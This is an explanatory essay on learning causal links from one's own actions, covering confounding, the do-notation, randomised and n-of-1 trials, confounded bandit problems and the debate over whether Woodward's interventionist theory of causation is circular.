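# Learning what leads to what from one's own experiments, and whether intervention presupposes causal knowledge

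## What is a means-end link, and why can acting reveal it when watching cannot?

An agent (a person, an animal or a machine) learns from its own experiments when it finds out what its actions bring about by taking them and noting what follows. Philosophers of causation, statisticians, psychologists and computer scientists all study this kind of learning. The agent is looking for a means-end link, which is the fact that doing one thing would bring about, or make more likely, another thing that it wants. For example, flipping a switch is a means to getting light, and watering a plant is a means to keeping it alive.

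An agent that only wanted to forecast could do without means-end links. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, points out that a creature able to watch but not to act would not need a notion of cause, because stable correlations would be enough. (Two things are correlated when learning about one changes the probability of the other.) Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, makes the same point with smoking. Suppose a gene caused both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself did no harm. Smoking would still be a good predictor of cancer, but quitting would not help a smoker avoid the disease.

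### The barometer

The usual example in this literature is a barometer. Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, but the reading has no effect on the storms. Air pressure is a common cause, or confounder, which means that it influences two things and so makes them correlated, although neither causes the other. Confounders are widespread in social data. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe a job-training programme that attracts people with more schooling or stronger motivation. These people tend to find work whether or not they enrol, so the programme's graduates could do better than everyone else even if the course taught them nothing.

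Suppose that in the barometer case, pressure is low with probability 0.3. The dial falls with probability 0.9 when pressure is low and 0.1 when it is high. A storm follows with probability 0.8 when pressure is low and 0.1 when it is high.

Over 1,000 typical days, pressure is low on 300 and high on 700. The dial falls on 270 of the low-pressure days and 70 of the high-pressure days, 340 in all. Storms follow on 216 of those 270 days and on 7 of those 70. An agent then takes hold of the dial for another 1,000 days and tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to push it down or hold it up.

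| | Days | Storms | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial falls by itself | 340 | 223 | 0.66 |
| Dial stays up by itself | 660 | 87 | 0.13 |
| Agent pushes dial down | 500 | 155 | 0.31 |
| Agent holds dial up | 500 | 155 | 0.31 |

The last two rows show that storms come on 31% of days whatever the agent does to the dial, the same rate as before it touched the dial. Nailing the dial in the upper position would therefore not help an agent that dislikes storms, although one that had seen only the first two rows might expect it to cut the risk from 66% to 13%.

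The correlation disappears because a fallen dial is evidence of low pressure only when pressure moves the dial. In that case, 270 of the 340 days with a fallen dial, or about 79%, are low-pressure days. If a coin flip decides whether the dial falls, low pressure occurs on 30% of the days with a fallen dial, the same rate as on other days.

### Causal graphs and the do-notation

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly causes. The barometer's graph has an arrow from pressure to the dial and another from pressure to the storm, but none between the dial and the storm. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Someone who added wind or humidity might find that pressure acts on storms through them, and would then redraw the arrows.

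An intervention is a change to one variable that comes from outside its usual causes and affects other variables only through that variable. Wang and colleagues explain that one represents it on the graph by deleting the arrows that run into the variable and leaving the rest alone. When the agent sets the dial itself, this removes the arrow from pressure to dial but keeps the one from pressure to storm.

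The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this operation a symbol in 1993, first Set(X = x) and later do(X = x), to keep setting a variable apart from observing it. For the barometer, the two probabilities come out like this:

P(storm | dial down) = 0.794 × 0.8 + 0.206 × 0.1 ≈ 0.66

P(storm | do(dial down)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The 0.8 and the 0.1 are the same in both lines, and only their weights change. Observing a fallen dial shifts the weights towards low pressure, while pushing the dial down leaves them where they were. Keeping the 0.8 and the 0.1 assumes that someone can interfere with the dial without changing how pressure causes storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes that do(X = x) refers to a different distribution, the one that would hold if someone set X to x, and not to an event in the original distribution that one could look up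 in a long enough weather record.

Means-end links are facts about what happens when an agent acts. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), which covers machines that learn by trial and error, sorts an agent's questions by three activities: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns P(y | x), the probability of y when x is observed. Doing concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when the agent brings x about. Imagining concerns what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, given what occurred. Doing and imagining are easily confused. Wang and colleagues separate them with an example from earlier work, in which a correct call of a coin toss pays $10,000, and you call heads and lose. Calling tails would have won you the money, but as a policy it is worth exactly as much as calling heads, so there is no means-end link to exploit.

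### Why watching falls short

Suppose the agent can see the dial and the storms but cannot measure pressure, and may never have heard of it. Its record consists of the first two rows of the table. A different world would produce the same two rows if the dial fell on 34% of days for reasons unrelated to the weather, and a fallen dial itself raised the chance of a storm from 0.13 to 0.66. More days of watching would make the figures more precise but would not help the agent tell which world it lives in.

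Setting the dial by coin toss would show the agent which world it is in. If the dial drives the weather, the agent would find a storm rate of 0.66 at one setting and 0.13 at the other, whereas if pressure drives both, it would find 0.31 at each. Woodward makes the general point that any two different causal structures imply different results for some possible intervention, even if they imply all the same observed correlations without one.

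Watching can sometimes reveal a means-end link, though. Suppose the agent has a pressure gauge and sorts its record by pressure. The probability of a storm is 0.8 on low-pressure days and 0.1 on high-pressure days, whether or not the dial has fallen. Once the agent holds pressure fixed, the dial and the storm are no longer correlated, so pressure "screens off" the correlation. According to Papineau, an agent should choose by comparing how often the result follows the action with how often it follows the action's absence. The agent should make this comparison at each fixed setting of the result's other causes, then average the differences, weighted by how common each setting is. In the barometer case, the difference is zero at both pressures, so the average is also zero, which matches what the coin-tossing agent found.

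The record has to include the common causes, but it need not include every cause of storms. Papineau notes that disciplines differ over how often one can trust a record to include all the common causes. Epidemiologists and social scientists tend to think a careful choice of variables will often be enough, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine hold that only randomised trials can justify a causal conclusion. (Going from correlations to a whole graph takes two further assumptions, the Markov and faithfulness conditions.) When it goes well, acting keeps the agent from being misled by common causes that they have not measured and may never have thought of.

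### What a revealing action needs

In the example, the agent learned the right answer by acting because it chose the days by coin toss. Suppose instead that it checks a pressure gauge each morning, pushes the dial down when pressure is low and holds it up otherwise. Storms now follow 80% of its pushes and only 10% of the mornings when it holds the dial up. This gap is wider than the one the agent saw by watching, even though the dial still has no effect on storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a similar case to show that choosing freely is not enough to reveal what causes what. The agent's pushes may be uncoerced, or even uncaused, but their results will still mislead it if the pushes are correlated with the weather.

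So the action must be independent of the other causes of the result. Such an action is called exogenous. Tossing a coin to decide whether to act is one way to ensure this, but any process unrelated to the weather would work.

Independence alone is not enough either. Suppose the agent moves the dial by changing the air pressure. It tosses a coin, lowering the pressure on heads and raising it on tails. The coin does not depend on the weather, yet storms follow at a rate of 0.8 after heads and 0.1 after tails. The agent would be wrong to conclude that the dial causes storms, because its action affected them through the air pressure. The placebo effect is a more familiar case, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability. A doctor gives patients a drug that has no effect on their disease, but they recover better because they have received treatment, so recovery is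 correlated with taking the drug. The no-side-route condition therefore requires that whatever sets X affect Y only through X.

How much this condition matters depends on what the agent wants to know. If it only wants to know whether doing *this* brings storms, its air-pressure experiment gave the correct answer, since lowering the pressure does bring them. The agent goes wrong when it concludes that the dial caused the storms and next time moves the dial by hand.

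In *Taking Control*, a doctoral thesis on manipulation in theories of causation, Strandin (2020) states the requirements informally. The agent's movement must cause a change in the thing it directly moves, may affect the outcome only through that thing, and must share no common cause with the outcome. It is enough for the movement to influence that thing without overriding every other influence on it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether income keeps parolees from reoffending, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models. If a randomly chosen half of them receive regular cash payments, their wages, savings and family help remain in place, but comparing the two halves is still informative.

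Philosophers disagree about whether everyday actions meet these requirements. Woodward thinks it plausible that, as an empirical matter, many voluntary actions do. Papineau denies that actions do so in general, giving the example of a parent choosing a school. Household wealth makes an expensive school more likely and also improves exam results by other means, so a simple comparison of schools will exaggerate what the school contributes. The parent at least knows about the money. In a harder case, from the same entry on causal models, a woman named Cheryl has an occasional potassium deficiency that makes her both eat bananas and get migraines. She cannot feel the deficiency and notices no craving when she grabs something to eat on her way to work.

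This case has the same structure as the barometer example, with Cheryl's own action in place of the dial reading. The deficiency is present on 20% of days. When it is present, she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. When it is absent, each probability is 0.1. In her own history, migraines therefore occur on about 65% of banana days and 12% of other days, but under both do(banana) and do(no banana) the probability of a migraine is 26%. Suppose she values eating a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. Using the probabilities from her history, eating has a much lower expected value than abstaining (about −12 against −2.4), but using the do-probabilities, eating has the higher expected value (−4.2 against −5.2). Her history misleads her even though it is a record of her own actions, because a cause she could not perceive influenced those actions.

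### Two questions, and a distinction

These examples all gave the graph in advance, but an agent in the world has only its actions and what followed them. The question is whether it can build causal knowledge from these, starting with a few simple links and using them to find others.

Suppose an agent reports that storms followed 80% of its pushes on the dial and 10% of the mornings when it left the dial up. This shows that pushing the dial causes storms if the pushes were exogenous and could affect the weather only through the dial, but not if the agent was pushing in response to the air pressure. The percentages are consistent with both possibilities, so to tell them apart the agent must know what caused its pushes and what else they affected. These are facts about causes, which raises the question of whether the agent needs causal knowledge before it can gain any. Strandin raises this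 difficulty even for randomised trials, which seem the safest case. A trial supports its conclusion only if selection for treatment was independent of every other cause of the outcome, and researchers have often not known whether it was.

The agent's difficulty with its own hand is a problem about learning from evidence, which is easy to confuse with a problem about what causation is or what causal claims mean. The second problem arises for interventionism, the view associated with Woodward that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Critics call this account circular because "intervention" is itself a causal term. Woodward is explicit that his principles are not claims about how anyone learns causal relationships. Someone may conclude from purely observational data that smoking causes lung cancer. Interventionism adds only that this person is thereby committed to a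 claim about what would happen if experimenters changed people's smoking.

Some philosophers answer the two questions separately. Strandin rejects interventionism as a theory of what causation is but still gives manipulation a special role in how agents come to know about it. Papineau explains causation by the structure of laws instead of by interventions, yet accepts the usual rationale for randomised experiments. Solving one problem would not solve the other. A philosopher who showed that the circularity in the definition is harmless would still have to explain where an agent's first piece of causal knowledge comes from. And a definition of "cause" that used no causal words would not help an agent work out whether its actions had been varying with the weather.

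## How can an agent turn its own actions into experiments?

An agent's record of its ordinary choices and the results that followed is often misleading about what those choices cause. In Papineau's school example, household wealth influences both the parents' choice of school and the child's exam results, so estimating the school's effect from such a record can produce a large error.

Suppose 30% of families are wealthy. Of these, 70% choose the expensive school, compared with 10% of other families. Children from wealthy families have an 85% chance of passing the exams at the expensive school and an 80% chance at the ordinary one. For other children, the chances are 55% and 50%. The expensive school therefore adds 5 percentage points to any child's chances. But the gap in pass rates is much larger, about 78% against 54%, because three quarters of the expensive school's pupils come from wealthy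 families, compared with one in eight at the ordinary school. A parent who compared the two pass rates would conclude that the expensive school adds 24 points.

Papineau notes that if people's choices were generally independent of the other causes of the results they want, they could learn what works by looking back over their past choices. Because choices are not generally independent in this way, such a record can make the worse option look better. In their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where the doctor gives treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. Suppose the youngest 40% of patients would recover on A and the youngest 30% would recover on B, so A is the better treatment. None of the doctor's patients on A recover, because they are all too old for either treatment to work, while 37.5%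 of the patients on B do. If the doctor had tossed a coin for each patient, 40% would have recovered on A and 30% on B.

The statistician Ronald Fisher met the same problem in farming in the 1920s. Farmers tended to put pesticide on their best land, which made the pesticide look more effective than it was. Fisher proposed letting chance decide which plots received it. This works for a farmer with many plots or a doctor with many patients, but a parent with one child cannot do it alone, because the method requires making similar choices many times or pooling results with others who face them.

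### Exploration

Computer scientists study repeated choices of this kind as "bandit" problems, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A learner repeatedly chooses among several actions, and each time sees only the result of the action it took. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) presents the standard bandit as a very simple causal model in which each available action is an intervention do(x).

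Exploration means taking actions other than those that currently look best, to learn their results. A common rule for exploring is called epsilon-greedy.

1. The learner keeps a tally for each action, with the number of times it has taken that action and the average result.
2. On most rounds, say nine in ten, it takes the action with the highest average so far.
3. On the other rounds it picks an action at random and ignores the tally.
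4. It adds the result to the tally and starts the next round.

To see why step 3 matters, suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 50%. The learner tries each once, and by bad luck A fails and B succeeds. If it always took the action with the higher average, it would now take B forever, because B's average would stay above zero while A's stayed at zero. If it instead chooses at random in one round out of ten, it will take A about once every 20 rounds, and A's average will eventually overtake B's. After that, it will still take B about once every 20 rounds, but it will get only about one fewer success every 200 rounds than if it always took A.

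In a randomised trial, the learner explores first, choosing actions at random for a fixed number of rounds, and then commits to whichever did best. If the trial is too short, the learner may commit to the wrong action, and if it is too long, the learner spends too many rounds on the worse one. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated this over 5,000 rounds for two actions whose success rates differed by 10 points. Learners that explored for 500 rounds lost less than those that explored for 100, 300, 700 or 900.

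Some rules explore without choosing actions at random. The upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to each action's average reward, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has taken that action. The learner then takes the action with the highest total. After 1,000 rounds, the bonus is about 1.18 for an action taken 10 times and 0.17 for one taken 500 times, so the learner retries actions it has rarely taken.

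With this rule, the learner's choice depends only on its tally. If the hidden causes of the result vary independently from one round to the next, they cannot influence the choice, so the learner's actions are exogenous even without a coin. The actions may stop being exogenous when the hidden causes persist. Suppose low pressure lasts for weeks, and a learner that dislikes storms decides each morning whether to push a barometer's dial down or hold it up. Storms follow its latest pushes, so it holds the dial up for the rest of the spell. Its choice now depends on the pressure, through the storms it has just seen. Choosing by coin toss every morning would prevent this.

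### Why a random choice works

Let A be the action, Y the result, and U all the other causes of Y that might also influence the agent's choice. However the agent chooses, the laws of probability give

P(y | a) = Σ_u P(y | a, u) P(u | a)

The rate at which y follows a is an average of its rates at each setting of the hidden factors, weighted by how often each setting occurs when the agent takes a. At the expensive school, for instance, 75% of the pupils come from wealthy families, so the pass rate is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.78.

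Now suppose a coin decides the action, and the coin is independent of U. Knowing which action the agent took then reveals nothing about U, so P(u | a) = P(u), and the formula becomes

P(y | a) = Σ_u P(y | a, u) P(u)

The right-hand side is also P(y | do(a)). Setting the action by intervention does not change how common each value of U is, and it does not change how Y responds to the action and U together. So when a coin decides, the rate the agent observes is the rate it would get by intervening:

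P(y | a) = P(y | do(a))

If a lottery assigned school places, 30% of the pupils at each school would come from wealthy families. The expensive school's pass rate would be 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.64, and the other school's would be 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.59. The 5-point difference would be the expensive school's own effect.

The agent only needs to count how often y followed a, without measuring U or knowing what it contains. The coin can be biased, landing heads 90% of the time for example, as long as the bias is the same whatever the value of U. With a biased coin, the agent learns more slowly about the action it rarely takes.

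The coin guarantees independence, but in any finite number of tosses the groups may differ by chance. Suppose an agent pushes a barometer's dial down on 500 days and holds it up on another 500, and storms come on 31% of days regardless of the dial. The storm rates in the two groups will typically differ by about 3 percentage points by chance alone. With four times as many days, the typical difference would be half as large.

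Papineau gives a proof of what the difference between the two rates measures. Suppose a child passes in exactly two kinds of case. Either the child goes to the expensive school and some further condition F holds (perhaps the child does well in small classes), or other causes G are enough for a pass at any school. At the expensive school the child passes if F or G holds, and at the ordinary school only if G does. If a lottery assigns places, F and G are equally common at both schools, so the difference in pass rates is

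P(F or G) − P(G) = P(F and not G)

This difference is the proportion of children for whom the school determines whether they pass, so a difference of 5 points means one child in 20. Nobody can tell from the lottery which children these are, so a parent who follows its result is relying on an average.

### The greedy casino

Sometimes the agent can do better than the average by using evidence that the coin discards. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with an imaginary casino that has two models of slot machine, M1 and M2. The casino has learned that two factors together predict which machine a gambler will choose: whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other. The gamblers do not know that these factors influence them.

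The casino fits the machines with sensors that detect drunkenness, and sets the chance of winning as follows.

| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler is inclined to play | M1 | M2 | M2 | M1 |
| Chance of winning on M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance of winning on M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 10% of the time when sober and 20% of the time when drunk, or 15% on average. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so the state sends inspectors. They recruit gamblers from the floor and pay each one to play a machine chosen at random. Each machine's payout rate, averaged across its row of the table, is exactly 30%, so the casino passes.

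Both machines pay out 15% of the time for gamblers who choose for themselves and 30% of the time for those the inspectors assign, so neither set of figures gives a gambler a reason to prefer one machine. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran several standard bandit algorithms on the problem, including epsilon-greedy and an upper confidence bound rule, and none chose the better machine more often than a coin toss would.

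Which machine is better depends on which one the gambler was inclined to play. The next table sorts the same chances of winning by that inclination.

| | Plays M1 | Plays M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined to play M1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Inclined to play M2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

A gambler who always plays the machine they are not inclined to play therefore wins 45% of the time, three times as often as one who follows the inclination. Even someone who could see both hidden factors could do no better, because that machine is the better one in all four situations. The gambler knows nothing about the sensors and may not realise that blinking lights have any influence, but the inclination is evidence about the hidden factors because they produced it.

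The inspectors correctly found that each machine pays out 30% of the time when players are assigned at random. They would be wrong only if they concluded that gamblers on the floor win 30% of the time, or that no way of choosing a machine could win more often. Skalnes (2022) therefore puts it too strongly for this case in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, when he writes that unobserved confounding can invalidate the conclusions of a random trial.

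### Recording the inclination before tossing the coin

A gambler could discover the second table with a small change to the inspectors' method. The gambler chooses a machine, stops just before playing, and writes down the choice. A coin flip then determines which machine the gambler actually plays. The gambler records the result along with both the intended machine and the one played. After enough rounds, the gambler compares the two machines' results separately for each intended choice.

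This works for the same reason as before. If i is the inclination and the coin is independent of both i and U, then

P(y | a, i) = Σ_u P(y | a, u) P(u | i)

The weights depend on the inclination but not on the action, so within each row of the table the agent compares the two actions under the same mix of hidden circumstances.

The gambler has to write down the inclination before seeing how the coin landed. Otherwise the coin might affect what the gambler remembered wanting, and the machines within each row would then have been played under different mixes of circumstances. People also change their minds while deliberating. According to Bareinboim and colleagues in the 2026 introduction, the inclination to record is the final one, which the agent would have acted on if nothing had interrupted it.

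With only two actions, an agent can fill in the table without interrupting anybody, provided it has both sets of figures. Half of the gamblers are inclined towards M1, and they win 15% of the time when they play it. When the inspectors assign everyone to M1, the average is 30%. If q is the rate at which people inclined towards M2 would win on M1, then

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q

so q = 0.45. With three or more machines this equation has more than one unknown, and the agent generally has to record inclinations and randomise.

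A second casino in the 2015 paper shows that records of people's own choices and records of random assignment can both mislead. When people choose for themselves, they win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, so M1 looks better. When a coin assigns the machines, they win 35% of the time on M1 and 37.5% on M2, so M2 looks better. But people inclined towards M1 win 40% of the time on M1 and 60% on M2, while people inclined towards M2 win 30% on M1 and 15% on M2. The best policy is again to play the machine one is not inclined towards, which wins 45% of the time.

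Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl compared three learners in simulations of both casinos. All three used Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with roughly the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. The first ignored its inclination and the second took it into account. The third also began with the record of how gamblers did when they followed their inclinations, so it mainly had to learn what happens when a gambler goes against them. The table shows how many fewer wins each learner averaged over 1,000 plays than a player who could see the hidden factors.

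| | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores inclination | 150 | 84 |
| Uses inclination | 11 | 13 |
| Uses inclination and the earlier record | 1 | 5 |

The loss of 150 matches the expected effect of winning 30% of the time instead of 45%. The simulated casinos were built to make inclinations informative, so the results do not show how informative people's real inclinations would be. Bareinboim and his co-authors argue in both works that hidden influences on choice are common, and the 2026 introduction cites research on subconscious decision-making in support. That research gives a reason to record inclinations, but an agent would still have to find out in each setting whether they help.

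In principle, an agent that considers its inclination cannot do worse than the best policy that ignores it, because the agent can also ignore the inclination. If no hidden factor influences both the inclination and the result, the inclination is useless and the two policies do equally well. Sometimes the inclination is informative but does not change what the agent should do. In the clinic, patients whom the doctor was inclined to put on A recover on neither treatment, while the others recover 50% of the time on A and 37.5% on B. The inclination tells the doctor something about who can recover, but neither group does better on B than on A.

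Keeping track of inclinations also slows learning. An agent with ten possible actions has ten averages to estimate if it ignores its inclinations and a hundred if it tracks them.

The agent should not always act against its inclination, either. When a process already runs without the agent, leaving it alone should be one of the actions the agent tries. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) gives an example in which intervening lowers the reward. A hidden variable U is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the agent does nothing, a mechanism sets X to the opposite value. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever X and U differ, so it is rewarded every time. If the agent sets X itself, to either value, X differs from U only half the time and the average reward falls to 0.5. An agent that tested only "set X to 0" and "set X to 1" would find them equally good and never discover that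 it should leave X alone.

### Sequences of choices

Many goals take several steps, and each step can change what the agent faces next. Bareinboim and colleagues extend the method to this case in the 2026 introduction. At each step, the agent observes its situation, forms an intention, records it, and only then chooses what to do. It then notes the reward and the new situation, and repeats the procedure.

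The agent has to record a new intention each time because its earlier actions affect the later ones. A shopkeeper who planned to restock on Tuesday may want something else after an unexpected delivery on Monday. The method combines the situation and the intention into one enlarged situation, then applies the usual techniques for learning sequences of actions. An action with a poor immediate reward can therefore be worth taking because of the situations and intentions it leads to.

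The introduction illustrates this with a shop. Each day the manager sees whether the stock is full and decides whether to order more. A hidden source of error affects both the manager's order and the day's profit. The example is set up so that the manager's intended order is always wrong, and the shop profits only on the one day in ten when prices happen to move in its favour.

If a profitable day is worth 1 and each later day counts for 10% less than the day before, the manager's decisions are worth 1 in total. An automatic system that sees the stock but ignores the manager can make a profit on 82% of days, for a total of 8.2. The best policy is to ask the manager what to order and do the opposite, which makes a profit on 90% of days, for a total of 9. A shop that replaced the manager would therefore lose useful information, even though the manager's own decisions rarely make a profit.

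More exploration does not close the gap between 82% and 90%. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that in some environments any learner that ignores its intentions will lose at least 0.08 per step on average, however long it continues. Their own learner's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. This result assumes that the hidden factors are drawn independently at each step, with fixed probabilities. If a manager's bad judgement came in long spells, this assumption would fail, and earlier days would contain evidence about today's hidden factor that the method does not use.

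### What a coin does not secure

Randomising by coin toss does not guarantee the no-side-route condition, which requires that the toss affect the outcome only through the cause being tested. If a coin toss determines who gets a drug, and patients know whether they got it, the toss also determines who expects to improve. That expectation can itself make patients report improvement, so the placebo effect can mislead an agent into crediting the drug.

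Suppose someone who sleeps badly wants to know whether a drug helps, so they toss a coin each evening to decide whether to take a tablet of it. They normally sleep 6 hours. Taking any tablet they believe in adds half an hour, and the drug itself does nothing. Over many nights they will find that they sleep 6.5 hours with the tablet and 6 without, and more nights will only make them more confident in the difference. Taking the tablet this way does help them sleep, but they would be wrong to credit the drug.

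Medicine can deal with this even with only one patient. In a single-person trial, or n-of-1 trial, a patient alternates between periods on a drug and periods on a dummy tablet that looks and tastes the same. The order is random, and a pharmacist keeps a record of it. The patient is "blind", meaning they do not know which tablet they are taking. Often the doctor is blind too, since a doctor who knew might sound more hopeful in some weeks than in others. In such a trial, the poor sleeper would average 6.5 hours on both tablets and could conclude that the drug adds nothing. Adding some periods with no tablet would also show how much the expectation alone increased their sleep.

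Randomising the order protects the patient from mistaking changes that would have happened anyway, such as a gradual recovery or a stressful month, for effects of the drug. It also lets them judge whether a good result was just luck. Suppose the trial has five pairs of periods, and a coin toss determines which period in each pair is on the drug. If the choice of tablet makes no difference to the patient's sleep, the chance that they sleep better in the drug period of all five pairs is 1 in 32. This design suits long-lasting, fairly stable conditions and treatments that take effect and wear off quickly. If a drug's effects last for weeks, they will carry over into the dummy periods, so researchers often leave a gap between periods or ignore the first few days of each.

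Blinding can fail. If a drug causes a dry mouth, the patient may be able to tell when they are taking it, and their expectations will then differ between the periods. Researchers sometimes ask patients to guess which tablet they were taking, but the answers can be hard to interpret, since a patient may guess correctly just because the drug worked. Many ordinary actions, such as moving to a new city or giving up coffee for tea, also cannot be hidden from the person who takes them. And people use blinding because they already know that expectations can affect health, so an agent that had never suspected this would have no reason to disguise the tablets.

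The experiment may also change how things normally work. Papineau gives the example of a drug trial in which patients become anxious because chance is deciding their treatment, and the anxiety disrupts a mechanism that works in the general population. Dummy tablets would not solve this, since the patients who get them are anxious too. The trial could be right that the drug does nothing for anxious patients but still be a poor guide to its effect on everyone else. The same can happen when an agent records its inclinations. If it knows that a coin will decide, it may not think the choice through, so the inclination it records may differ from the one it would have acted on without the coin.

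Finally, the coin has to be independent of the other causes of the result. Suppose an agent pushes a barometer's dial only if the first bird it sees out of the window is a gull. If gulls come inland before storms, the agent will push the dial more often when a storm is coming, even though its rule may feel as arbitrary as a coin toss. A real coin is less likely to have this problem, though this leaves open how the agent could know that it doesn't. An independent coin can also fail if someone can predict it. If a casino knew how each toss would land, it could set its payouts to match, and the gambler would then learn little from the results about how the machines pay when nobody knows what the gambler will do.

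## Is it circular to explain causes by interventions?

Critics call interventionism circular because it explains "cause" by "intervention", which is itself a causal term. They have meant different things by this charge. To distinguish these meanings, we need the exact definitions from Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003).

### Woodward's definitions

Woodward begins with direct causes. Italics mark the causal words here and in the rest of his definitions.

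X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if and only if some possible *intervention* on X would *change* Y (or the probabilities of its values) while one *holds fixed* every other variable in V.

Holding a variable fixed is also an intervention on it. Strandin argues that "change" is a causal notion too, though less obviously, because a change in Y is a difference between Y in the undisturbed system and Y in a system whose causal structure the intervention has altered.

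Woodward holds the other variables fixed because influences can cancel out. Suppose exercise burns fat but also makes people eat more, and the two effects on their weight cancel exactly. Making people exercise would then leave their weight unchanged. Making them exercise while holding fixed how much they eat would lower their weight, so exercise counts as a direct cause of weight relative to a set of variables that includes eating.

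The more general notion is a contributing cause, which may act through intermediate steps. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of *direct causes* leads from X to Y, and some *intervention* on X would *change* Y with the variables off the chain *held fixed*. The philosopher Michael McDermott gives an example in which a chain alone is not enough. A dog bites a bomber's right hand, so she presses the detonator with her left. The bite causes the left-handed press, which causes the explosion. But the bite does not cause the explosion, because without it she would have set off the bomb with her right hand.

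An intervention on X with respect to Y needs an "intervention variable" I that meets four conditions. In the barometer example, X is the dial, Y is the storm, and I is the agent's hand, which moves the dial according to a coin toss.

| Clause | What it requires | In the barometer example |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | I *causes* X. | The hand moves the dial. |
| I2 | I acts as a *switch*: at some of its values, X stops *depending* on its other *causes* and depends only on I. | While the hand grips the dial, air pressure cannot move it. |
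| I3 | Every *causal path* from I to Y goes through X. | The hand does not affect the weather, except perhaps by moving the dial. |
| I4 | I is statistically independent of any variable that *causes* Y along a *path* that avoids X. | The hand does not push the dial down more often when pressure is low. |

The only non-causal relation in the four clauses is the statistical independence in I4, and one must know which variables cause Y to know where that independence matters. Woodward has since accepted interventions that meet every clause except I2, such as the cash payments to parolees, which leave their wages in place. This removes one causal requirement but keeps the other three. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2013), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, trace the resulting loop from "contributing cause" to "intervention" to "intervention variable" and back to "contributing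 cause".

The intervention only has to be possible in a weak sense. Woodward allows even a physically impossible intervention, provided one can describe it coherently and has grounds for working out what would follow. For example, the moon's position affects the tides, but any process strong enough to shift the moon might also disturb the tides directly, which would violate I3. Newtonian theory still lets us work out how the tides would change if the moon were moved without that disturbance.

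### Three charges of circularity

One complaint is that Woodward's book does not reduce causation to something non-causal, such as regular succession. Woodward agrees that it doesn't. He doubts that a reduction is possible, given how many attempts have failed, and aims instead to show how causal ideas are related. Menzies and Price, by contrast, hoped to base a reduction on the experience of acting. Gijsbers and de Bruin think the complaint begs the question, since it assumes that a theory of causation must be reductive.

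A theory that doesn't reduce causation to something noncausal might still have no content. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward answers this worry with cases where interventionism conflicts with rival theories, which it could not do if it had no content. For example, if a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, interventionism counts the failure as a cause of the death because watering would have saved the plant. Some rival theories require a continuous process that carries energy or momentum from cause to effect. No such process ran from the gardener to the plant, so these theories don't count the failure as a cause.

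Circularity would be more damaging if the analysis of "X causes Y" relied on that same claim, because an agent would then have to know whether the dial causes storms before it could find out. Woodward replies that the clauses in his definition of an intervention concern other causal facts. To recognise the hand as an intervention, the agent needs to know that the hand moves the dial, that it affects the weather, if at all, only through the dial, and that its movements do not vary with the air pressure. The agent does not need to know whether the dial causes storms, and can then learn this by watching whether storms vary with the dial. Woodward adds that people do learn from experiments, which would be hard to understand if they could recognise an intervention on X only by already knowing what X causes.

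This is a good reply for any one causal claim. Strandin objects that Woodward set out to define a relation, "is a direct cause of", and not a particular claim about dials and storms. By the usual standard, an explicit definition should let a reader replace the defined expression with other words wherever it occurs. If a reader replaces "direct cause" with Woodward's definition, and then "intervention" with the four clauses, the result still contains the word "cause".

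Causation also comes back at every later step, which leads to the charge that the analysis never ends. For the dial to cause storms, something must be able to cause the dial to move in the right way. For the hand to be that cause, something must be able to intervene on the hand, something else on that, and so on, unless the series loops. Woodward accepts this too, but thinks it means only that nobody can define causation in non-causal terms or gain causal knowledge without already having some. He thinks every method of causal inference shares this limit, which the philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarized as "no causes in, no causes out".

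Gijsbers and de Bruin are less sure that rival theories face the same problem. A theory that explained causes by observed correlations might wrongly treat a falling barometer as a cause of storms, but a beginner with no causal knowledge could at least start using it, by counting how often events occur together.

### Is it a theory of meaning or of testing?

In his 2004 review of Woodward's *Making Things Happen* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that Woodward's appeal to other causal facts works only for a theory of how to test causal claims. Someone running a test can draw on whatever else they know, but an answer that uses the word "cause" about a different pair of variables does little to explain what the word means.

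Woodward can't offer only a theory of testing, though, because his definition allows interventions that nobody could carry out. De Regt accepts such interventions in an account of what causal claims mean, but not in an account of how to test them. So Woodward needs a theory of meaning to cover causal claims about the moon, and a theory of testing to answer the charge of circularity.

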